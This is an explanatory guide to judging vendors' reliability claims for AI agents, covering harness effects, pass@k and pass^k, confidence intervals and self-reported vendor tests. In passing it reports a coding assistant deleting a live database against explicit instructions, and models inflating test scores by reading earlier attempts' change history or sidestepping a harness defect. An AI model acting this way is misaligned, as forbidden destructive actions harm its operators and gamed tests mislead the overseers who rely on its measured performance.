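# Checking vendors' claims that an AI agent is reliable

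## What a reliability claim about an AI agent asserts

An AI agent is a system that takes several steps and uses tools to carry out a task. It is built on a language model, a program that generates text in response to text. A customer-service agent, for instance, may read a complaint, look up the order in the shop's database, check it against the returns policy and send a refund through the payment system. A chatbot running on the same model might only explain how to ask for the refund. Vendors now sell agents for customer support, expense approval, accounting and software work. Buyers want to hand over work without watching every step, so vendors advertise how dependably their agents do it. Before checking such a claim, a buyer has to establish exactly what the vendor is claiming, and about what.

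### Products sold as agents

Some vendors rebrand older products, such as chatbots, AI assistants and software that replays scripted office routines, as agents even though the products lack substantial agentic capabilities. The research and advisory firm Gartner (2025) calls this "agent washing". It estimated that only about 130 of the thousands of companies selling agentic AI were "real".

That number deserves less weight than its frequent repetition suggests. Gartner published it in a June 2025 press release without listing the 130 vendors, explaining how it counted them or giving a test for telling a real agent from a relabelled one. The release also describes a poll of 3,412 webinar attendees, but Gartner asked them how much their organizations were investing in agents, not which vendors were genuine. The estimate is best read as an analyst firm's judgement, now well over a year old,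 that relabelling was common. Buyers can learn more by questioning individual vendors. CIO Dive, a trade publication for technology executives, suggests asking vendors to define what they mean by an agent and to be specific about what theirs can do. Buyers can also ask whether the software chooses its own steps or follows a fixed script.

### The model, the harness and the product

The model is the trained network that generates text. The harness, also called a scaffold, is the software around it that supplies instructions, passes the model's requests to tools, feeds back the results and decides when to retry or stop. The product is what the customer gets, which is a particular model in a particular harness, with default settings and connections to the customer's systems and documents. The vendor may or may not have made the model. According to Ramp's *Policy Agent Overview*, Ramp, which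 sells expense-management software, runs its expense reviewer with OpenAI's help. By contrast, the customer-service agent Fin, from the software company Intercom, runs on models trained for it.

A score for one of these does not apply to the others. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from the developer of the Claude models, points out that anyone who tests "an agent" is testing the harness and model together. Changing the harness can change the score substantially. On SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark (a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule) of software problems, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% in a standardized harness and 55.4% in Anthropic's own Claude Code, according to *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026). In a test of banking conduct rules, *The Harness Is the Model* (2026) found that one model handled 93.6% of 156 cases correctly when the harness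 included a reviewer, and 82.1% when the model could reach the bank's policy only by searching for it. That model ranked first among those tested in the first harness and last in the second. Another model's score barely changed between the two.

Researchers disagree about how general such effects are. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (2026) found them in particular pairings of model and harness, with no harness consistently ahead, and argued that comparisons of harnesses need a baseline for how much the score changes when the same agent runs again. It also cites a case in which one harness went from 19.1% to 73.4% once researchers connected it properly to the benchmark, so some reported harness effects may be due to faulty connections. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) measured how well rankings of models survive a change of harness, on a scale where 1 means close agreement. It found 0.85 on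 one benchmark and 0.15 on another, though the low figure had a very wide margin of error. A buyer does not need to wait for researchers to agree, because the buyer will run one combination of model and harness and needs evidence about that combination.

An agent's reliability also depends on the parts of the product around the model. In March and April 2026, some users complained that Claude Code had become worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced the complaints to three changes in the product: a lower default setting for how long the model reasons, a bug that kept discarding the model's earlier reasoning, and an instruction to write more briefly. The service that gives developers direct access to the models was unaffected, so a test of the model alone could have shown no decline while the product was getting worse. Anthropic's own tests did not reproduce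 the problems at first either.

### Capability and reliability

Capability is what an agent can do at least some of the time, and reliability is how dependably it does it. An agent that has repaired a difficult piece of software once has shown capability, even if it fails on the next attempt. A modest system can be very reliable within a narrow job, so a vendor that relabels a script as an agent may truthfully claim a high success rate.

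"Reliability" itself covers several things. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, surveyed practice in aviation, nuclear power, car-making and industrial process control, and drew from it four dimensions, for which they then built separate metrics:

- Consistency: does the agent behave the same way when it repeats a task under identical conditions?
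- Robustness: does it keep working when someone rewords the request, a tool fails or a data format changes?
- Predictability: can it recognize when it is likely to be wrong?
- Safety: how severe are the consequences when it fails?

"Safety" has a narrow meaning here. The study did not cover deliberate attacks, so good scores on all four dimensions would not show that an agent can withstand a fraudster.

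An average success rate can hide large differences between agents. Suppose two agents each succeed 60% of the time. One always completes the same 60 tasks in 100 and always fails the other 40. The other has a 60% chance of success on each attempt at any task. A company can use the first agent by sending the 40 tasks it fails to people, but it can't do this with the second because any task might fail. In an example from Rabanser and colleagues, an airline's agent receives the same refund request five times under the same policy, approves it three times and denies it twice. Two customers in identical circumstances could then get opposite answers, which may cause legal and reputational trouble.

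Two agents with equal accuracy scores can fail in very different ways, so we can't assume that agents will become reliable as models improve. Rabanser and colleagues accept that an agent with perfect accuracy would also be perfectly consistent, but they note that current agents are far from perfect on realistic tasks.

### The forms the claim takes

In marketing, the claim usually appears as an accuracy percentage, a benchmark result, a resolution rate, a demonstration or a certificate. Some of these are factual statements, and the law may require advertisers to have evidence before making them.

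Ramp, for example, uses an accuracy percentage. It reports on its help page that early customers cut manual reviews by about 85% "while maintaining 99%+ accuracy", and in its launch post it advertises 99% accuracy in enforcing expense policy, with 10–15% of expenses passed to people. Ramp doesn't define accuracy on either page. It could mean agreement with the written policy or with human reviewers. Ramp's dashboard tracks agreement with reviewers separately. It is also unclear whether the 99% includes the expenses passed to people. Excluding these, the hardest cases, would make the figure easier to reach.

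Not every vendor publishes such a number. Mendral sells agents that diagnose failures in automated software builds. In *How We Know If Our Agent Is Right*, Alba reported the agent's completion rate (96.6%), median time and average cost after 36,564 investigations in 60 days. The completion rate measures how often the agent finishes an investigation, not how often its diagnosis is right, and Alba wrote that Mendral still could not honestly express the agent's accuracy as one number.

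Benchmark claims can be even vaguer. Fin's product page lists "#1 in performance benchmarks" among its selling points, a claim that includes neither a benchmark nor a score. A ranking like this compares an agent with its competitors but doesn't show how often it fails, which could be one task in twenty or one in two.

For customer-service agents, the usual figure is the resolution rate, the share of conversations that a vendor counts as settled by its agent without a human. Intercom advertises an average of 76% for its agent, Fin, across more than 12,000 customers. Under Intercom's published billing rules, a resolution is "confirmed" when the customer indicates satisfaction, and "assumed" when the customer leaves after an answer without asking for more help. If a frustrated customer gives up, the conversation therefore counts as resolved and Intercom charges for it, unless Fin detects the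 frustration and hands over to a person. If the customer later returns to the conversation for more help, Intercom removes the resolution from the count.

Fin's *AI Resolution Rate*, a guide for buyers, warns that differing definitions of "resolved" can change reported rates by 20 to 30 percentage points, and tells buyers to ask whether a vendor counts people who stop responding. It also states that Fin counts only "genuine, positive resolutions", which is hard to reconcile with the billing rule. The rule has confused even Intercom's staff. After the forum user bosbeest (2025) complained in *Fin's flawed resolution assumption*, the company corrected what it had told customers at an event about which conversations it bills.

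*The AI resolution rate gap*, which Jovanović wrote for the support vendor Outlearn, gives the largest estimate of how much a resolution rate rises when customers who leave silently are counted as resolved. Jovanović recounted 29,003 of Outlearn's conversations. The rate was 45.9% when only those the agent closed without a human counted, and 94.3% when every customer who left without a word was added. Jovanović presents the higher figure as a ceiling, since some of those customers had surely not got what they needed. Outlearn benefits from casting doubt on its rivals' figures, but the recount still shows how much the definition alone can change a rate when nearly half of all conversations end in silence.

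A vendor can also imply that an agent is reliable by demonstrating it, without giving a number. Visitors to Fin's site can click a sample procedure "to see Fin in action", and elsewhere they can put their own questions to its voice agent. A sample picked by the vendor is good evidence of capability but very little evidence of reliability, because the viewer sees only one or a few runs under favourable conditions. Visitors' own questions are a somewhat harder test, but still a small one.

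Finally, a certificate transfers the claim to an outside party. Intercom announced that it had earned certification under AIUC-1, a standard written for AI agents by the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company. Fieldguide (2026), which sells agents to accounting firms, announced that its AIUC-1 certificate "validates" that its agents operate safely in high-stakes work. The financial software company BlackLine joined them in November 2026, as CPA Practice Advisor (2026) reported. None of these announcements amounts to a success rate. The claims a certificate can support depend on which product version, configuration, tasks and period the auditor examined.

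Vendors also use "reliability" in an older sense, to mean uptime, the share of time a service is available. Fin promises reliability on its home page alongside a 99.8% service-level agreement, which concerns uptime. Uptime doesn't measure how often an agent is right.

### What "95% reliable" leaves out

Consider a vendor that tells a buyer "our agent is 95% reliable". The sentence has a number in it and sounds checkable. To check it, the buyer would need at least the following:

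- Which version. Fin reports 226 product updates in 2025. Its home page gives the 76% average for more than 12,000 customers and its buyers' guide gives the same 76% for more than 8,000, although Fin also reports that the rate climbs by about a point a month. Neither figure carries a date.
- Which tasks. By the estimates in Fin's guide, typical resolution rates run from 60% to 84% in online retail and from 35% to 55% in healthcare. A figure earned on order tracking is a poor guide to insurance disputes.
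- What counts as success. Anthropic's guide gives the example of an agent that ends by announcing that it has booked a flight. The test should look for a reservation in the database.
- How many runs. Microsoft (2026) advises developers to run each test scenario at least five times, because a single run can be an outlier. Nineteen successes in 20 runs and 1,900 in 2,000 both come to 95%, and the smaller test leaves far more room for luck.
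- Under what conditions. Microsoft also warns that results from Linux machines may not carry over when most users are on Windows. Tidy requests and tools that never fail can flatter an agent in the same way.
- Measured by whom. Tim Sanders, head of research at the software review site G2, told CIO Dive that he struggles to rely on reliability statistics supplied by vendors, whose products work well in the lab and then meet a messier world.
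- How bad the other 5% is. The failures might be polite requests for human help. They might also resemble a case that Rabanser and colleagues cite, in which the coding assistant of the company Replit deleted a live database despite instructions forbidding it.

A vendor could address the first six points in a paragraph. The last takes more work because the vendor has to record what went wrong in the failed runs as well as count them.

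### Assisting a person and acting unattended

Whether even a fully specified 95% is good enough depends on what the buyer will allow the agent to do. Suppose an agent gets 90% of 1,000 refund requests right. If it drafts decisions for a clerk to approve, the clerk has 100 errors to catch but may still save a good deal of time. If it pays out directly, the money may be gone before anyone notices the errors. Rabanser and colleagues similarly argue that an agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be a useful assistant but an unacceptable autonomous system. They suggest that organizations set minimum levels of consistency and safety before an agent moves from a closed trial into live use.

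The same product can fall on either side of this line. Ramp's agent recommends approval, rejection or review, and refers unclear cases to a person. Customers can also let it automatically approve expenses that clearly comply with policy. Ramp's launch post gives the example of a company with 2,000 card transactions a month. If people review 10–15% of them, the agent settles 1,700 to 1,800 alone, and at 99% accuracy it gets 17 or 18 of those wrong every month. Those errors are probably worth the work saved if the expenses are five-dollar coffees, but might not be if they are payments to suppliers. Each manual review that the agent replaces saves work but also removes a chance for somebody to catch a mistake.

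## The arithmetic of repeated attempts: pass@k, pass^k and sample size

An AI agent can complete a task on one attempt and fail it on the next, partly because the underlying model's output is somewhat random. Vendors and researchers therefore run agents several times and combine the results into one score. Depending on which of two common scoring methods they use, the same agent can look almost perfect or barely usable. Even a well-chosen score may rest on too few runs, or too few different tasks, to support the vendor's claim.

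### At least once, or every time

Suppose an agent completes a certain task with probability p on each run, and the outcome of one run doesn't affect the next. The agent fails any one run with probability 1 − p, and it fails k runs in a row with probability (1 − p)^k. The chance that at least one of k runs succeeds is what remains:

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

The chance that all k runs succeed is p multiplied by itself k times. Researchers write this measure with a caret and read it "pass hat k":

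pass^k = p^k

For a single run, pass@k and pass^k are equal, and the figure is usually called pass@1. With more runs, pass@k rises and pass^k falls. If p is 0.8, an agent has a 99.9997% chance of succeeding at least once in eight runs and a 16.8% chance of succeeding in all eight.

Pass@k comes from research on programs that write code. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, adopted it from earlier work and used it to test Codex, an OpenAI model, on 164 programming problems. Codex solved 28.8% of them with one attempt each and 70.2% with 100 attempts each. Counting a problem as solved if any of the 100 attempts worked made sense because every problem came with unit tests, short programs that check whether a piece of code works, so a computer could discard the failures. A further-trained version of Codex solved 37.7% of the problems with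 one attempt each and 77.5% when the researchers used the tests to choose from 100. Most of that benefit disappeared when they chose without the tests, since the attempt to which the model had given the highest average probability was correct for only 44.5% of the problems.

Pass@k therefore suits work in which a failed attempt does little harm and is easy to catch, such as drafting code that must pass a company's own tests. It doesn't suit refunds, because the customer gets the result of the first attempt. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) introduced pass^k for customer service and similar work. In this benchmark, from the AI company Sierra, agents deal with simulated customers of a shop and an airline. On every run of a task, the customer wants the same thing and the database starts in the same state, but the customer's wording varies. Pass^k is the chance that the agent gets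 all k conversations about the same task right. A company should ask for it when the same request will come up again and must be handled correctly each time.

### Estimating the measures from a few runs

Nobody can observe p directly. A tester has n runs of a task, of which c succeeded, and has to estimate from those. The obvious method is to put the observed success rate c/n into the formulas, which statisticians call a plug-in estimate. Chen and colleagues showed that this gives biased results for pass@k, and they used a different estimate, which considers every possible group of k runs among the n. Yao and colleagues give the matching estimate for pass^k:

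pass@k ≈ 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

pass^k ≈ C(c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to pick k items out of n. The pass^k estimate is the share of groups of k runs in which every run succeeded.

Take 8 successes in 10 runs. There are 45 ways to pick eight runs out of ten, and only one of them consists entirely of successes, so the estimated pass^8 is 1/45, or 2.2%. The plug-in estimate is 0.8^8, or 16.8%. It is tempting to conclude that one of these must be a mistake, but the real trouble is that ten runs say very little about eight successes in a row. If the agent's true success rate is 80%, a ten-run test can produce only these estimates:

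| Successes in 10 runs | How often this happens | Estimated pass^8 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10.7% | 100% |
| 9 | 26.8% | 20% |
| 8 | 30.2% | 2.2% |
| 7 or fewer | 32.2% | 0% |

Over many such tests, the group-counting estimates average the correct 16.8%, although no single test can give that figure. The plug-in estimates would average about 28.7%, because a lucky result raises the eighth power more than an unlucky one lowers it. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (Milletarì and Kundu, 2026) shows that the plug-in estimate of pass^k is too high on average whenever k is above 1 and the agent neither always succeeds nor always fails. The two estimates get closer with more runs. From 80 successes in 100 runs, the group-counting estimate of pass^8 is 15.6%, and the plug-in estimate is 16.8%. Averaging over many tasks reduces the noise in the group-counting estimate,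 so a benchmark with hundreds of tasks and ten runs of each can produce a usable overall pass^8 even though its figure for any one task is nearly useless.

The number of runs per task also limits how large k can be. *What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify* (Singh and Singh, 2026) proves that n runs of each task generally determine pass@k only up to k = n, however many tasks the tester adds. For larger k, agents that would produce identical test results can have different pass@k values. The same limit applies to pass^k. A vendor that ran each task five times and quotes a figure for 20 consecutive successes has therefore added an assumption, and a buyer can ask what it was.

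A vendor or author may have calculated pass@k and pass^k figures from an assumed success rate without running any tests. *Pass@k vs Pass^k* (2025), an explainer for developers, imagines an agent with a 70% success rate and calculates a pass@3 of 97% and a pass^3 of 34%. *The Evaluation Context Protocol (ECP)* (2026), a proposal for a common way of testing agents, attributes the same two figures to "empirical testing" and cites another source. The figures may have come from an experiment, but they are exactly what the formulas give for an assumed 70%. Measurements on a varied set of tasks would rarely match the formulas this closely, because an agent's success rate differs from task to task.

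### What an average hides

Repeated runs can distinguish the two kinds of agent described earlier, which have the same average success rate but fail in different patterns. Suppose Agent A completes the same 80 of a company's 100 tasks every time, while Agent B has an 80% chance of completing each task.

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| pass@1 | 80% | 80% |
| pass@8 | 80% | 99.9997% |
| pass^8 | 80% | 16.8% |

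If a tester runs each task once, both agents complete about 80 tasks, so the results don't distinguish them. A second run of each task starts to show the difference. Agent A passes 80 tasks twice and fails 20 twice. Agent B, on average, passes 64 tasks twice, fails 4 twice and gets mixed results on 32. A large gap between pass@k and pass^k therefore means that success depends heavily on chance, as *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) points out. When the two are close, the agent mostly fails the same tasks each time.

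A real agent's chance of success varies from task to task. In *Bank-World* (2026), a benchmark of banking work, one model passed 6 of 25 tasks on all eight runs, failed 8 on every run, and had mixed results on the other 11. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (Li, Ko and colleagues, 2026) reports a pass@1 of 66.5% and a pass^20 of 47.5% for Claude Opus 5. An agent with a 66.5% chance on every task would have a pass^20 of only 0.03%. Raising an average success rate to the power k can therefore greatly underestimate pass^k, so the tester has to estimate pass^k for each task and then average the results.

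### The same request or different customers

Pass^k is also easy to mistake for the chance of serving k customers in a row. The explainer *Pass@k vs Pass^k* gives its imaginary agent a 34.3% chance of handling three consecutive flight rebookings, which is correct if every booking has the same 70% chance of success. But it also suggests that more than half of customers might need human help. That doesn't follow, because 34.3% is the chance that a batch of three contains no failures. On average, 30% of customers would need help, regardless of how many the airline had.

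When tasks differ in difficulty, pass^k is higher than the chance that k randomly chosen requests will all succeed. Suppose eight customers each bring a request picked at random from the company's 100 tasks. Each customer has an 80% chance of bringing a request that Agent A can handle, while Agent B has an 80% chance of success on any request. For both agents, the chance that all eight customers get what they asked for is 0.8^8, or 16.8%. But Agent A has a pass^8 of 80%, so a vendor that presented this as the chance of satisfying eight customers in a row would overstate it almost fivefold. The two figures are equal only when all tasks are equally hard.

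A company needs pass@1 to predict how many of 1,000 customers an agent will fail, which is about 200 for each of the two agents. Pass^k helps predict whether those failures will cluster on the same kinds of request.

An agent's chance of success can also depend on how a customer makes the request. *AgentWorld* (Agarwal, Das and colleagues, 2026) reports pass rates of 50% and 100% on the same task for simulated customers with different personalities. Its customer-support experiment had only 19 simulated conversations, so the difference may well be luck. Still, a benchmark whose simulated customers are all polite and clear can't show how an agent handles rude or unclear ones.

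Even for one task, pass^k predicts the next k runs only if, as *Bank-World* states, the runs are independent and alike, with the same configuration throughout. If the payment system goes down, an agent may fail eight refunds in an hour, even though its test runs suggested that eight failures together were almost impossible. A model or harness update changes the configuration, and so changes p.

### Errors over many steps

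A long task gives an agent many chances to go wrong, so an agent with high per-step accuracy can still have a poor success rate for the whole task. If an agent gets each step right 99% of the time, and errors are independent, it has a probability of 0.99^50, or about 61%, of completing 50 steps without a mistake. To raise that to 95%, it would need to get about 99.9% of steps right. Yao and colleagues found that shop tasks were harder when they required more changes to the database.

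The calculation assumes that errors at different steps are independent. If the agent misreads the customer's request in one conversation out of 100 and then gets all 50 steps of that conversation wrong, each step is still right 99% of the time, but 99% of conversations contain no mistake. At the other extreme, errors might never occur together, so that half of all conversations contain exactly one. A per-step accuracy of 99% is therefore consistent with anywhere from 50% to 99% of conversations being free of mistakes. The formula also assumes a constant error rate, but the rate may change if the agent loses track of earlier information as a conversation grows. Some mistakes also don't ruin the result, since an agent that searches for the wrong order may notice and search again. A buyer who needs to know how often the agent finishes a 50-step job should test it on whole jobs.

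Independence also matters when a vendor adds a second model to check the first. Suppose the agent gets 5% of cases wrong, and so does the checker when it judges the same cases. If their errors are independent, both are wrong on only 0.25% of cases. If they fail on the same cases, both may be wrong on 5%, and the checker would catch none of the agent's errors. Butler and Finelli's 1993 paper, *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, describes a similar problem in conventional software. Knight and Leveson tested 27 separately written versions of one program on a million inputs, and the versions failed together far more often than independence would predict. A vendor that multiplies the two error rates needs evidence that the errors are independent.

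### How many runs a claim needs

Statisticians express the uncertainty in a test result with a 95% confidence interval, a range calculated by a method that captures the true value in about 95% of tests. For 45 successes in 50 runs, the interval runs from about 79% to 96%. A vendor with that result can advertise a 90% success rate, but it can't rule out that its agent fails one time in five.

| Result | Success rate | 95% confidence interval |
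|---|---|---|
| 19 of 20 | 95% | 76% to 99% |
| 45 of 50 | 90% | 79% to 96% |
| 180 of 200 | 90% | 85% to 93% |
| 1,900 of 2,000 | 95% | 94% to 96% |

Narrowing the interval gets expensive, because halving its width takes about four times as many runs.

These figures come from Wilson's method, which works reasonably well for small samples. Miller (2024), *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, a statistical guide from Anthropic, gives a simpler formula meant for tests with many questions: the success rate s, plus or minus 1.96 times the square root of s(1 − s)/n. With 45 successes in 50, it gives 82% to 98%, and both ends are too high. With 50 successes in 50, it gives an interval of zero width, as if the test had proved the agent perfect. Milletarì and Kundu warn against reading an estimated error of zero this way.

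If an agent completes n test runs without a failure, its true failure rate could still plausibly be as high as 3/n, a bound known as the rule of three. An agent with failure rate f gets through n independent runs without failing with probability (1 − f)^n, which drops to 5% when f is very nearly 3/n. After 50 runs without a failure, the true failure rate could therefore still be as high as about 6%. An agent that fails on average once in 100 runs has a 61% chance (0.99^50) of passing all 50, so a flawless trial of that size is weak evidence of 99% reliability.

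A tester needs about 300 runs without a failure to support a claim of 99% reliability, and about 3,000 to support 99.9%. If one run fails, the tester needs roughly 4,750 runs in all to support the 99.9% claim with the same confidence. A vendor that advertises 99.9% should be able to show a test of about that size, on one version of its product.

### Why reruns can't replace new tasks

To claim 99.9% for a customer's whole workload, the vendor needs those 3,000 runs to be on tasks picked independently from that workload. If an agent issues one particular refund correctly 3,000 times, the vendor learns a lot about how it handles that refund but almost nothing about how it handles changes of address.

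Milletarì and Kundu show how large the error can be with a simulated test of 20 tasks, each run 20 times. The average success rate was 48.25%. An analyst who treated the 400 outcomes as 400 separate tasks would calculate a standard error, the typical size of the error due to chance, of 2.5 percentage points. The correct standard error for performance on tasks of that kind in general was 7.3 points. This widens the interval around the average from 43%–53% to about 34%–63%. Adding more runs of the same 20 tasks kept shrinking the incorrect standard error, but the correct one stayed large because the test still covered only 20 tasks.

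Reruns remove some of the uncertainty. In Miller's example, where the chance of success on each task is spread evenly from 0 to 100%, running each task twice cuts the variance (the square of the standard error) by a third, and running it four times cuts it by half. More reruns can't cut it by more than two thirds, because the rest comes from the choice of tasks. A tester who can do 400 runs and wants a good estimate of the average should generally use 400 different tasks. A tester who wants to measure consistency has to use fewer tasks and run each one several times. *APEX-Agents* (2026), a benchmark of professional work, uses many tasks and repeats them, running each of 480 tasks eight times. It bases its confidence intervals on the 480 tasks, not the 3,840 runs.

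Different tasks may be so similar that their results are not independent. Miller cites a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, where treating every question as independent made the standard error look a third of its true size. An agent test made up of ten rewordings of each refund request has the same weakness. If the vendor picked easy tasks, adding more runs or more tasks of the same sort will not correct the result.

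Testing two agents, or two versions of one agent, on the same tasks makes the comparison much more precise, because a hard task tends to lower both scores. Milletarì and Kundu used 104 banking-support tasks to compare a model before and after further training. Its average success rate rose from 47.9% to 62.4%. The standard errors of those averages were 3.0 and 3.4 points, but the standard error of the difference, calculated task by task, was only 1.2. The success rate fell on 28 of the 104 tasks, though some of those falls are probably noise. A company that depended on the affected tasks would still want to see these falls before accepting the update, and the overall average doesn't show them.

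### Failures too rare to test for

When a single failure could do serious harm, the rule of three requires a daunting number of runs. Supporting a claim that an agent fails at most once in a million runs takes about three million runs without a failure. At five minutes a run, one copy of the agent would need more than 28 years of continuous work. A vendor could run many copies at once, but it would have to pay for all of them and finish before the product changed, which could happen within days at Fin's pace of updates.

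Aviation software faces far stricter targets. Butler and Finelli, who worked at NASA, considered a system whose probability of failure during a ten-hour mission must not exceed one in a billion. One such system would run for more than a million years on average before failing, and with 10,000 copies running, the first failure would still take 114 years. They allow an exception for a system that receives inputs rarely and that testers can run very fast. At one input a day and a tenth of a second per test, the wait drops to 1.3 years. Few agents would qualify, since their runs usually take much longer than a tenth of a second.

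Fixing every bug that testing exposes doesn't avoid the problem either, because the common bugs turn up early and each remaining one takes longer to find. Butler and Finelli looked at a program that failed on 98% of inputs after programmers had removed one bug and on less than 0.1% after they had removed six. If that trend continued, the programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to meet the aviation target, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years.

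Littlewood and Strigini (1993) reached a similar conclusion in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* by asking how well a period without failures predicts future reliability. If an observer knows only that a system has run for 1,000 hours without a failure, the evidence justifies only even odds that it will run for another 1,000 without one. A much stronger claim needs other evidence, such as a very simple design or long experience with nearly identical products. For complex software, they found that all the evidence combined often fell short of what the most critical uses required.

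Engineers have drawn opposite lessons from this. Some reject probabilities for design faults and would rely on good development practice instead. Others have defended certifying systems without proof of a one-in-a-billion claim, on the grounds that such proof is impossible. Littlewood and Strigini (2011) disagreed with both camps in their review of the debate, *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*. They argued that probability is the natural way to state how much doubt remains, even if it shows that nobody has good grounds for confidence in a system before it goes into use. They also denied having set a fixed limit on what testing can show, saying that the limit depends on the system and the evidence available. Ashmore (2014) likewise argues in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful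 case, though probably not in all.

A vendor can also advertise a required failure rate as an achieved one without testing it. Strigini (2025) recalls that in the 1980s Littlewood began asking how Airbus salespeople had come to present a one-in-a-billion requirement for the company's computerized flight controls as fact. A buyer can likewise ask a vendor that claims its agent is "99.99% reliable" whether the figure is a design target or a measurement and, if it is a measurement, ask to see the 30,000 runs.

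Cheap computing lets testers simulate a system's surroundings, which makes very long tests more practical than they were in 1993. Littlewood and Strigini observe that the doubt then shifts to the test itself, including how it checks whether each result was correct. For an agent, that check may be a script that inspects a database or another language model acting as judge. If this check misses half of all failures, 3,000 runs without a recorded failure support a claim of only 99.8%, and running the test for longer will not reveal the scoring error.

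## Tests that vendors run and report themselves

Most figures that vendors advertise come from tests they designed, ran and scored themselves. Enough runs on enough tasks will reduce the effect of luck, but the score still depends on which tasks the vendor chooses, how it builds the harness, what budget it sets for each run, which judge it picks and which results it publishes. Each of these decisions can be defensible and still raise the score, so a vendor can report a flattering result without fabricating data.

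### Choosing the tasks

The easiest way for a vendor to raise an agent's success rate is to test it on easier work. Fin's guide for buyers, *Resolution Rate vs. Deflection Rate*, compares an agent that resolves 85% of password resets with one that resolves 65% of everything customers ask, including refunds and technical faults. The first agent has the higher rate but may do far less of the company's work. Fin advises buyers to ask which queries the vendor includes in the total when it calculates the rate.

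Anthropic's guide to testing agents distinguishes capability tests from regression tests. A capability test starts with tasks the agent mostly fails, so that developers have something to improve. A regression test checks that the agent can still do what it used to do, and its pass rate should be close to 100%. Once the agent passes most of the tasks in a capability test, developers can move them into a regression test. A vendor that advertises "98% on our internal test suite" may therefore be quoting a regression test, which shows only that the agent can still do nearly everything it could do before the latest update.

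A set of tasks can also be one-sided. When Anthropic's developers built tests for web search in their chat product, they included questions the model should look up and questions it should answer from memory. With only the first kind, a model that searched for everything would have looked perfect. An agent that paid every claimant would score 100% on a refund test made up only of valid claims.

Sometimes a vendor drops tasks from a public benchmark. When OpenAI launched its model GPT-4.1 in April 2025, it advertised a score of 54.6% on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 software problems. OpenAI explained only in a note that it had left out 23 problems whose solutions wouldn't run on its systems, and that counting them as failures would lower the score to 52.1%. OpenAI has since stopped using the benchmark, partly because every leading model it tested could reproduce human-written fixes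 from the answer key.

### Building the harness

Anthropic's guide recommends that an agent work roughly the same way in a test as it does in the product. The test setup can change the score greatly. Claude Opus 4.5 first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, which asks agents to reproduce the results of published research. An Anthropic researcher then found that the scoring rejected an answer of 96.12 because the answer key had 96.124991…, that some instructions were ambiguous, and that some tasks involved chance, so nobody could reproduce their results exactly. After Anthropic fixed these faults and switched to a less restrictive harness, the score rose to 95%.

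These repairs look justified, although the two scores don't show how much of the gain came from the new harness. But a vendor has more reason to look for faults when a score is disappointing. If it repairs only the faults that hurt its own agent, its scores will rise even if every repair is correct.

A favorable result can be just as faulty. Arize, which sells tools for testing agents, gives an example in *Tips from Anthropic on building agent evals you can trust*. Buleandra, an engineer at Anthropic, was about to send the company's researchers results in which a newer model seemed much better than an older one. Buleandra then read the records of the runs and noticed that the newer model habitually limited the number of rows its database queries returned, which happened to avoid a defect in the test harness. Once Buleandra fixed the defect, much of the improvement disappeared.

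Traces of earlier runs can also inflate a score. In some of Anthropic's internal tests, Claude gained an unfair advantage by reading the change history left by previous attempts. Ordinary settings can affect scores too. OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 did better on the benchmark ARC-AGI-3 when the model was set to keep its earlier reasoning and the software was set to condense long histories. A customer whose product uses other settings may not get the higher score.

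### Setting the budget

A vendor can also raise a model's score by allowing more attempts at each task. When Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it published two scores on SWE-bench Verified. The model scored 72.5% normally and 79.4% with a method that made several attempts in parallel, discarded those that broke existing tests and used a scoring model to choose among the rest.

The 79.4% comes from a more demanding measure than pass@k, because the method had to select one answer without access to the answer key. The method also costs more to run than a single attempt, so comparing the 79.4% with a rival's single-attempt score would mean comparing two different products.

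In *Pass@k is Mostly Bunk*, Brooker (2026) mocks the "exponentially better results" that testers get simply by raising k, the number of attempts allowed at each task. Brooker works on agents at Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud-computing business. A buyer should ask whether the product makes as many attempts as the tested system did, and how much those attempts cost.

### Choosing the judge

METR (2025), a group that evaluates AI models, tested an agent built on Claude 3.7 Sonnet on real software issues. The agent passed the automated tests written by the software's maintainers on 38% of the issues, with a margin of error of 19 points. METR's reviewers then read 15 of its submissions and found none that a maintainer could accept without changes. The agent had often got the core function right, and the automated tests checked little else. METR, which had nothing to sell, published both findings,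 but a vendor could truthfully have advertised the 38% alone as its agent's success rate on real software issues.

Work such as customer support has no automated tests of this kind, so vendors often use an LLM judge, a language model that decides whether a run succeeded. Suppose an agent succeeds in 70% of conversations, and the judge accepts every success and a fifth of the failures. The vendor will report a 76% success rate. Anthropic's guide recommends comparing the judge's verdicts closely with those of human experts, and letting the judge answer "Unknown" when it lacks enough information. A vendor that has made this comparison can tell a buyer how often the judge and the experts agreed.

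The vendor must also decide whose interests define success. On a flight-booking task, Claude Opus 4.5 found a loophole in the airline's policy and got the customer a better result than the benchmark's designers had foreseen. The benchmark scored this as a failure. Anthropic's guide calls it a better solution for the user, but an airline that bought the agent to apply its policy might well also consider it a failure.

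### Choosing which results to publish

A vendor with many customers can advertise the result from its most successful one. Anthropic's *Intercom provides customer service tech that delivers up to 86% resolution rates* also reports that Intercom's agent, Fin, averaged 51% when newly installed. AWS's case study of Fin, headed "up to 90 percent", reported an average of 56% within 30 days. Intercom used technology from both companies, so a high number for Fin also advertised their products.

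Customer-service vendors commonly run and report their own tests. On 5 September 2026, Jovanović read the public pages of twelve such vendors for Outlearn, a competitor. Ten published a resolution rate, ranging from 60% to 98%. Three of the ten led with "up to", and two others published only individual customers' results. None of the ten stated how many conversations the percentage covered.

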